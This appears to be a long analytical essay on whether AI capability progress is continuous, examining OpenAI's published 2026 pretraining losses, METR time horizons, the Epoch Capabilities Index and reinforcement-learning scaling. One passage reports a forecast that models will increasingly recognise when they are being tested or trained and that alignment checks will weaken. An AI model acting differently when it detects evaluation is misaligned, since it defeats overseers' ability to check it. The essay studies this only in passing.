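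A late discovery could have a larger effect because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Ngo considers whether ideas and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more compute makes each new idea less important, and steady growth in compute smooths out uneven progress in ideas. If they are complements, more compute makes each idea more valuable. Suppose a new method at first halves the compute needed for a given result, and this advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. If researchers find the method only after compute has grown a millionfold, it will cut the compute needed by a factor of 16.

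Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from substitutes towards complements, as researchers relied less on expert knowledge of each task and more on general methods that use compute well. Most other technologies are therefore a doubtful guide to AI. Ngo suggests comparing it with fields in which an essential resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

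Developers also do not design their networks in detail. An optimising procedure sets the parameters, and people understand neither the parameters nor the procedure very well, so they could easily miss an important principle. Developers cannot always specify what they want, either. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped that the resulting skills would be useful elsewhere. Ngo argues that if companies build HLMI this way, the crucial abilities could be side effects of training for something else, as Christiano says they were in human evolution.

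Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano's view in the comments on Ngo's essay. Shah compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. The physicist's knowledge of algebra increases suddenly, while their ability in physics, which they were working on all along, improves steadily. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, and culture came later. Shah thinks that even if people were no better at optimising than evolution, progress would be continuous as long as they kept choosing AI systems for their usefulness. Ngo replied that people can spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while unused potential builds up.

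Both arguments apply to AI, but at different stages. Within a pretraining run, gradient descent reduces the loss, and usefulness is a by-product, as Ngo says. Between runs, developers do select for usefulness, as Shah says, but only among the models that training produces. Their choices can smooth the field's progress only if they have enough models to choose from.

Ngo also suggests that usefulness may have thresholds. Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the one before. The skill will last for about ten generations on average, but at 95% it will last for about twenty. Small gains in accuracy can greatly increase how much culture a species accumulates. If AI abilities have similar thresholds, careful selection for usefulness could still lead to abrupt progress. Ngo describes these arguments as speculative, and reports moving only slightly towards expecting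 a very fast takeoff as a result of writing the essay.

### When one run could move the field

A reader of the online essay *Continuity Assumptions* points out that developers build separate models rather than a continuum of AI systems. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, for example, was discrete. Whether a sudden jump during one training run becomes a jump for the field depends on how far apart those models are.

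Ord estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, if one company or another releases a new leading model every two months, each model has about 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. An ability that takes a threefold increase to develop would then emerge over two or three releases. If a single company leads and releases a model only every 18 months, each step is about 42-fold. The ability would then probably develop entirely between two releases, and the public would see the whole change at once.

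A training run can surprise the field only if it produces an ability that earlier models lacked. Induction heads could not surprise anyone today, because every leading model acquires them almost at the start of training. An ability that first appeared in the last tenth of the largest run ever attempted would be new to everyone. The developer might see it coming by testing saved versions of the model during training, if it had a suitable test. Outsiders would have no such warning, and if the developer kept the finished model for internal use, they would see a larger jump in ability between the successive models they could study.

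Competition between companies does not necessarily produce models with intermediate levels of an ability. Companies that train similar networks on similar text may acquire the ability at about the same loss, as happened in Du and colleagues' experiments. If several companies reach that loss within a few months of each other, the field gains the ability suddenly even though no company dominates it. Differences in data, architecture and luck would make the change more gradual.

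People can soften the effects of a jump by doing what their AI systems cannot. Ngo notes that an animal has to manage every part of its life to survive, whereas an AI system can be valuable while a person handles the parts of the job it does badly. A sudden improvement in one of those parts then saves only some of the labour. This protection weakens as people do less of the work. If a person's only remaining task is to check a model's results, a model that suddenly learns to check them reliably can do the whole job alone.

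## OpenAI's loss record compared with what its models could do

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5 and described what the models could do at several levels. These figures allow a rough test of the analogy on leading models.

### The published figures

The figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* are for base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. Each model predicted the same text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress. OpenAI preferred loss to benchmarks before the essay was published. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, reports that the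 GPT-4.5 team treated loss and perplexity as its core metrics.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity (loss) | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Later models | 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
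| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | No date given | 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, not specified |

All these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by only 23%, and the typical probability models gave the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. At the forecast loss, that probability would be about 50%, as if the model had narrowed each token down to two equally likely candidates.

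Loss did not fall steadily across the models released between GPT-4 and 2026. IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o (May 2024), 0.876 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and 0.902 for o3 (April 2025). Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4 after almost three years. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large.

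Loss therefore fell sharply at first, stayed flat for a long time apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply in 2026. Abilities kept improving while loss was flat, largely through reinforcement learning and written reasoning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. A reader who saw only the table could easily but wrongly conclude that loss and ability moved together throughout.

### Mathematics at a loss of 0.76

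The mathematics results are Pachocki's best evidence that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. For more than a year, OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved mathematics problems. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki says colleagues who had worked in mathematics found this surreal, because they had long thought about some of the problems. He infers that an equally sudden change is plausible in deep-learning research.

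People had long tested earlier models on open problems, so this is better evidence of a new ability than a single impressive demonstration would be. But the results do not show that the ability appears at a loss of exactly 0.76. If the last model without it had a loss of 0.82, the threshold could lie anywhere between the two.

Zvi accepts Pachocki's account but questions whether the lower loss caused the mathematical gains, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Better post-training or more computing time per problem could have contributed. To isolate the effect of loss, researchers would have to give two base models with different losses the same post-training and the same computing time, then compare how many problems they solved.

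A steady gain in reliability could also have produced the sudden run of results that OpenAI's staff saw. A proof is an all-or-nothing task of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, because one wrong step can ruin it.

Anthropic's and Google's models, like OpenAI's, were producing proofs. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

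The timing fits the idea that companies training similar networks on similar text reach the same abilities at about the same loss, but it fits equally well with several companies having adopted similar reinforcement learning. Measuring Claude's loss on OpenAI's code would help distinguish the two explanations. If it were well above 0.76, the threshold would seem to apply only to OpenAI's models.

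### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's estimate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 rests on 13 OpenAI base models. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. They showed an unreleased internal model on the graph but left it out of the fit.

The change in pace greatly affects forecasts. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months, and a fall to 0.68 would take just over six. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same falls would take 2.7 and 3.6 years.

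However, the earlier line fits its own period rather poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year, but took a year at most. Loss then fell by only about 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The earlier slope averages a steep drop and a plateau, and it would be much shallower if the record began with GPT-4.

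Counting only models that set a new low changes the result in the opposite direction. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the lowest loss fell by about 0.05 a year. Pachocki does not date the mathematics model, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, and puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after a model from around March. If the mathematics model dates from about September 2026, then from GPT-4.5 onward the lowest loss fell by about 0.07 a year, which is less than 50% faster than before.

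A comparison of ordinary products could reasonably leave out GPT-4.5 because it was unusually large. But people who use the loss record to forecast HLMI may want to include it, because they want to know the best that companies can build.

### A change of slope, not a jump in level

AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires an earlier trend, and the record contains at least three. The table shows how far ahead of each trend the mathematics model would be if the whole fall in loss had come in a single step. It uses September 2026 as the model's date.

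| Earlier trend | Earlier fall per year | Later fall | Equivalent progress at the earlier pace | Time taken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau from GPT-4 to o3 | 0.004 | 0.902 to 0.76 | about 36 years | 1.4 years | about 34 |
| METR's line up to February 2026 | 0.022 | about 0.90 to 0.76 | 6.4 years | 0.6 years | about 6 |
| Record lows from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.05 | 0.876 to 0.76 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | less than 1 |

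Only the plateau baseline gives a lead of more than ten years, the minimum for a moderate discontinuity. It is also the least reliable baseline, because Pachocki's figure for GPT-4 is rounded, and changing it by 0.005 in either direction would change the slope by more than half.

The fall was also spread over several models. On Zvi's reading of the graph, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The base model of GPT-5.6 Sol was somewhere near 0.82, and later models went below 0.80. A change of slope therefore describes the record better than a jump in level. METR's method cannot settle this by itself, because it fits two lines that have to meet, so even a real jump would appear as a bend.

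The mathematics results may still have been a jump. The number of famous problems AI had solved stayed close to zero for years and then rose quickly, while the loss passed through ordinary intermediate values. Gwern and Yudkowsky warned about this when gradualists cited GPT-3's place on the perplexity trend.

### Catching up or a faster pace

If the training recipe had stayed fixed while compute grew by a constant factor each year, loss would have fallen by less each year, not more. Something other than movement along one scaling curve must therefore explain the bend in the loss record.

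gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem and released a backlog of improvements all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from around March, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. The company had also accumulated more computing power than it had used for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with larger runs. Outside estimates put the length of its biggest runs at three to four months, which leaves time for another scale-up before GPT-6.2. gw presents this as the hypothesis that others must beat, not as established fact.

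OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

A rough calculation also supports the idea of a backlog. Ord's figures for the industry imply that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. If OpenAI's pretraining had kept up with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, its effective compute would have grown about 930-fold. Under the Chinchilla formula, that would have cut the reducible loss by 64%. OpenAI should then have reached a loss of about 0.65 by the end of 2025 if the irreducible loss of the code is 0.50, or about 0.74 if it is 0.65.

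The actual loss was still around 0.90, so the plateau fits the scaling laws less well than the fall that followed. However, the Chinchilla exponents come from general text and may not apply to code.

If OpenAI was mostly catching up, loss should fall more slowly in 2027, once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If its methods now improve faster than before, loss should keep falling as steeply in 2027. Zvi sees a further gap between the internal model and GPT-6.2, which slightly supports continued progress, but the internal model could belong to the same round of catching up.

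A change at one company also may not reflect a change across the field. nostalgebraist (2024) makes this point about Epoch AI's capability index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the blogger still updates. The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but the speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models began to rise faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Someone who followed whichever company was ahead might think the field had accelerated twice, when each company had accelerated once. OpenAI's loss record could be misleading in the same way if rivals had steadily improved their pretraining while OpenAI's stood still.

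### Possible faults in the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi reports a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.958 per new token (0.91 / 0.95). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054 rather than 0.006.

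An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not have caused the fall in 2026, which came long after the switch. Correcting for it would reduce the acceleration but not remove it.

The test set is another concern, because OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out code. Random error is probably not the main problem. If penalties on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats and the set contains 100,000 independent tokens, the average has a standard error of 2 / √100,000, or about 0.006 nats. An error of that size would make the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 meaningless, but it is far too small to explain a fall of 0.14. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which makes the error larger, but every model is tested on the same tokens, so much of the error cancels in a comparison of two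 models.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. It could happen if newer models predicted this particular code better for reasons unrelated to general ability. They may have trained on more code, on code written in a similar style, or on documentation for software that did not exist when GPT-3.5 finished training. Such a change in early 2026 could bend the loss curve for code without changing the trend for history books or chemistry papers.

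Measuring the same models on other text would test this. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures how well language models predict text from 546 separate domains, because a single average hides differences between them. If OpenAI's models showed the same bend across most domains, Ord's worry would be much weaker. If only code showed it, the record would be a measure of programming skill, which matters a great deal for AI research but is narrower than intelligence.

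### How the unknown floor changes the picture

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, so even a perfectly accurate record would not show how much progress a given fall in loss represents. The table below applies the Chinchilla relation to three possible values of the irreducible loss. Each entry is the factor by which effective compute would have to grow to produce the fall.

| Fall in loss | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.50 | Floor of 0.65 |
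|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.91 to 0.76 (GPT-4 to the mathematics model) | 3.3 | 21 | 300 |
| 0.76 to 0.69 (middle of the forecast range) | 1.9 | 8 | 830 |

If the loss floor is zero, the next step would be about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If the floor is 0.65, the next step would be larger than all the progress since GPT-4, even though loss would fall less than half as much as it has over that period. If the floor is above 0.70, loss could not fall to any value in the forecast range.

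Pachocki's forecast of further advances at 0.68 to 0.70 therefore depends on the floor being lower than that. He also expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence, which makes the record hard to interpret. A slowdown on the graph in 2027 could mean that OpenAI had run out of improvements, or that its models were predicting the code almost as well as possible. The loss alone would not show which explanation was right, and the two have very different implications for HLMI.

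### Comparing companies

Microsoft provided the first direct comparison with another developer. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code and got a loss of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman said was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the losses are in the same units. The result partly addresses the worry about artefacts, since it shows that a model from outside OpenAI can reach a low loss on OpenAI's code. A single model cannot show whether Microsoft's progress also bent in 2026.

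Most companies use different tokenisers and would have to convert their losses to bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

If OpenAI's tokens average 4 bytes on this code, a loss of 0.819 is 0.295 bits per byte. A competitor whose tokens average 3.5 bytes might report a lower loss of 0.75, but that is 0.309 bits per byte, so its model would be slightly worse at predicting the code.

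Conversion does not remove the effect of training data. If OpenAI's models were trained on other parts of the company's codebase and MAI-2 was not, equal losses would understate MAI-2's general ability. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two sets of models looked better, and companies have an interest in choosing text that favors their own models. Kaplan has since published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Zvi argues that companies need not wait for comparable figures, because the change from one model to the next within a company is the most useful information at first. That change is enough to detect an acceleration, but not to tell whether two companies' models are equally able.

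### Abilities nobody placed on the curve

Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki had already conceded that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He still considers loss the best single measure of general intelligence, because new abilities repeatedly appeared as loss fell, but Yudkowsky considers it a poor guide to danger because it cannot be used to predict what a model will be able to do.

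Models with lower losses have shown abilities in conversation, reasoning and mathematics that earlier models lacked. But Pachocki matched each ability to its loss after seeing both. His table has only a few loss levels, and models were also improving in many other ways, so he could easily have made a similar table using training budgets or release dates.

His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because he made it in advance, but "further transformative capabilities" is too vague to be clearly proved wrong. He is more specific in predicting that current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well, and that models will more often recognise when someone is testing or training them. Researchers could measure both now and again when a model reaches 0.70. They could also make a testable forecast for mathematics by fixing a list of open problems and publishing in advance how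 many they expect such a model to solve.

Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks loss is a better basis for such limits than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for the efficiency gains that improve pretraining.

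The proposal assumes that models with the same loss have roughly the same hidden abilities, whoever built them. Du and colleagues' experiments support this for models trained on the same data, but companies do not share their data. The proposal also assumes that a developer can choose a safe stopping point without knowing the loss at which the next abilities will appear. If a dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.73, a limit of 0.70 would not prevent it, because the model would reach 0.73 first.

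## Progress that pretraining loss does not record

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yet its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. That gain is about the same as GPT-4's lead over Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Zvi attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

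Ranking the models by loss puts them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores 138 on the index, compared with 147 for o3.

### Learning from answers a program can check

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with automatic tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training procedure subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.

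If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a chance of less than 2%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on abilities that pretraining has already produced but not made reliable.

OpenAI measures loss before any of this happens. Measuring it afterwards would not capture the gain either, because predicting what people write and solving a problem are different aims. Suppose that at one step of a proof, 30% of writers choose an approach that works and 70% choose one that fails. The best predictor assigns the approaches those same probabilities. Its average loss at that step is 0.61 nats, and it gets the step right in 30% of its own proofs. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of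 the working approach to 99%, the model almost always gets the step right, but its average loss at that step on human proofs rises to 3.23 nats.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a pretrained base. V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model, followed 25 days later. Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 133 and 140, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the difference equals roughly 13 months of progress. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain, since R1 was also trained on written examples of reasoning.

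### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) measuring how results improve with this kind of training. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

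R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 61% for their best recipe. If a model starts at 21% and B is 2, it reaches 41% at C_mid, 53% at twice that compute and 60.6% at ten times that compute, after which more compute could add only about 0.4 percentage points.

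The curve was smooth and predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the forecast closely. But they extrapolated to only twice the compute, whereas Marin's pretraining forecasts extrapolated to 300 times. They also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable fits.

The choice of recipe affected the ceiling, sometimes through details that look minor. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that were ahead at small budgets had lower ceilings, so comparing them only in short runs would have favored the wrong ones. A larger pretrained model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

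Pretraining loss also has a limit, but developers have kept reducing it through many orders of magnitude of compute. A single reinforcement learning recipe can achieve most of its possible gain within one order of magnitude. Long-run progress therefore depends on repeatedly raising the limit, which resembles the stack of S-shaped curves that Ord and Gwern described.

Part of the recent progress may also have come from a rapid increase in reinforcement-learning compute that companies cannot repeat. Khatri and colleagues report that this compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. For R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Starting from that share, a company could increase reinforcement-learning compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining compute,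 and two tenfold increases would go well past that point. After that, reinforcement-learning compute could grow mostly only as fast as the whole training budget, which grows much more slowly.

### Reasoning for longer

Developers can also let a reasoning model write more before it answers, or make more attempts at a problem. Pretraining loss does not measure any improvement from this, as OpenAI acknowledges, because it is calculated from the model's predictions of text that somebody else wrote, which the model makes without working anything out first.

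The simplest way to use more compute at run time is to make repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and a program can recognise a right answer, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, and at least one of 50 will succeed 99.5% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Extra attempts would mainly help with the remaining tasks.

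Longer reasoning can also change what a model can learn. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 during reinforcement learning, it improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure the return on spending directly. It estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains distinguishable from random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person becomes as good value as the AI, and for these models it ranged from $0 to $3,300. On this task, the return on extra spending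 fell faster for AI than for people, although newer models did better than older ones.

### How the capabilities index works

Since loss misses all of this, most people follow progress through benchmarks. No single benchmark covers many years, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. The ECI combines them with a formula that psychologists also use to score exams:

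expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

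On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 73%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 155 should score 95%. Each additional five points of capability adds less to the score as it approaches 100%.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

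### How a time horizon is measured

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which METR usually reports at a 50% success rate. METR's collection now has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks, times them, and estimates how long the other tasks would take. Each model attempts each task several times.

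METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

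The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The estimate of how fast horizons have grown recently depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) switched to a larger collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

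### Testing for a change of slope

Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models comes from a test it published in April 2026. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

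The fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 index, showed no bend. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a bend.

Other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on each of the three measures. The test is therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the change happened at one moment. It also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because companies introduced both within a few months.

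All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, it should appear in these fields. HLMI would also have to do work that can't be checked automatically, and the three measures provide little evidence about that. Infobae reports that METR gave a similar caution in its study of Anthropic, saying that the company's index consists of easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gains.

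The three measures may also share a fault. Many of the harder benchmarks date from 2024 or later and focus on the step-by-step problems that reasoning models are good at. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of much longer ones. If the newer or longer tests separate models more sharply than the formulas allow for, steadily improving models would seem to speed up when they moved from one set to the next. The agreement between the measures would then be weaker evidence that progress sped up than it seems.

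### Does a new method count against continuity?

The first reasoning models fell far short of the ten-year lead that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. OpenAI's o1-mini came out less than three months after the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored about 6.6 points more. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months, so o1-mini was less than a year early. The lead over the old trend has since grown to nearly three years. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, while extending that trend from GPT-4 gives about 146 for June 2026.

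Christiano's account fits the development of reasoning models reasonably well. People had been prompting models to reason step by step since at least 2022. The first models trained to do so were limited, and better ones followed every few months, so getting from ordinary chatbots to o3 took more than one release.

But the pretraining curve would have been a bad basis for predicting this outcome. OpenAI's loss stalled for more than two years while ability rose faster than before. Someone who extrapolated the loss in 2023 would have expected it to keep falling and ability to rise with it. As in Gwern's example of Go, progress continued only because researchers found another method.

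The bend is therefore evidence that model capabilities improve continuously, but also evidence against treating a scaling law as the cause of that continuity. How reassuring the continuity is depends on whether the next method also scales up gradually. Reinforcement learning started at a few percent of the compute and took several model generations to scale up. If a new method could use a whole data centre from the start, there would be much less time between its weak and strong versions.

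### Smooth on which axis?

This comparison has so far treated a point on the ECI as a fixed amount of progress, but there is no good reason to think it is one. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the formula behind the index. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Loss has a proper unit, but it measures prediction, and nobody knows how to convert it into units of ability.

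The choice of axis can make the same progress look steady or explosive. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the time horizon each year. This progress is a straight line when plotted in ECI points but a steep upward curve when plotted in hours.

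AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity also depends on the axis. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and then to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 ten weeks later.

| Assumed earlier trend | Pace from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Equivalent progress at that pace | How early Opus 4.6 was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
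| Straight line in hours | 1.8 hours a year | 7.2 hours | 4.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Steady doubling | 2.3 doublings a year | 1.3 doublings | 7 months | 4 to 5 months |

This one update added more hours to the horizon than all earlier progress combined, though it was slightly ahead of schedule when measured in doublings. METR prefers steady doubling because its 2025 paper found that this fitted the record much better than a straight line in hours. That is a sound reason for using it to forecast horizons, but it does not show that each doubling is an equal step towards HLMI. Going from one minute to two may change what people can delegate much less than going from one week to two, or much more.

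Stretching or compressing the score scale does not change the order of the models or their release dates. No non-reasoning model matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 did so five and a half months later, and this interval is the same on any such scale, although the two models' margins of error overlap and could change it. The claim that reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast depends much more on the scale. The non-reasoning leaders since GPT-4 scored between 126 and 138 and the reasoning leaders between 137 and 162, so a scale that stretched the lower range and compressed the upper one could remove most of the difference in the rate of improvement.

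This is a serious problem for any argument about HLMI that relies on the shape of a curve. It is less serious for a forecaster who asks when a model will first achieve something specific, such as completing a month-long software project.

### Uncertainty at the frontier

Even a forecast of that kind needs accurate measurements of the best models, which are the hardest to measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace.

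Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), found that the most important source of the uncertainty is the choice of tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which it did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

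The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, a strong model should almost never fail at easy tasks, so a few such failures make the curve shallower and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Across the reasonable alternatives Barry tried, the 50% estimate varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimate by a factor of 2.

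The human times are also noisy. About one timed attempt in five differs from Barry's estimate of the task's true length by more than a factor of three. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that seem longest, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

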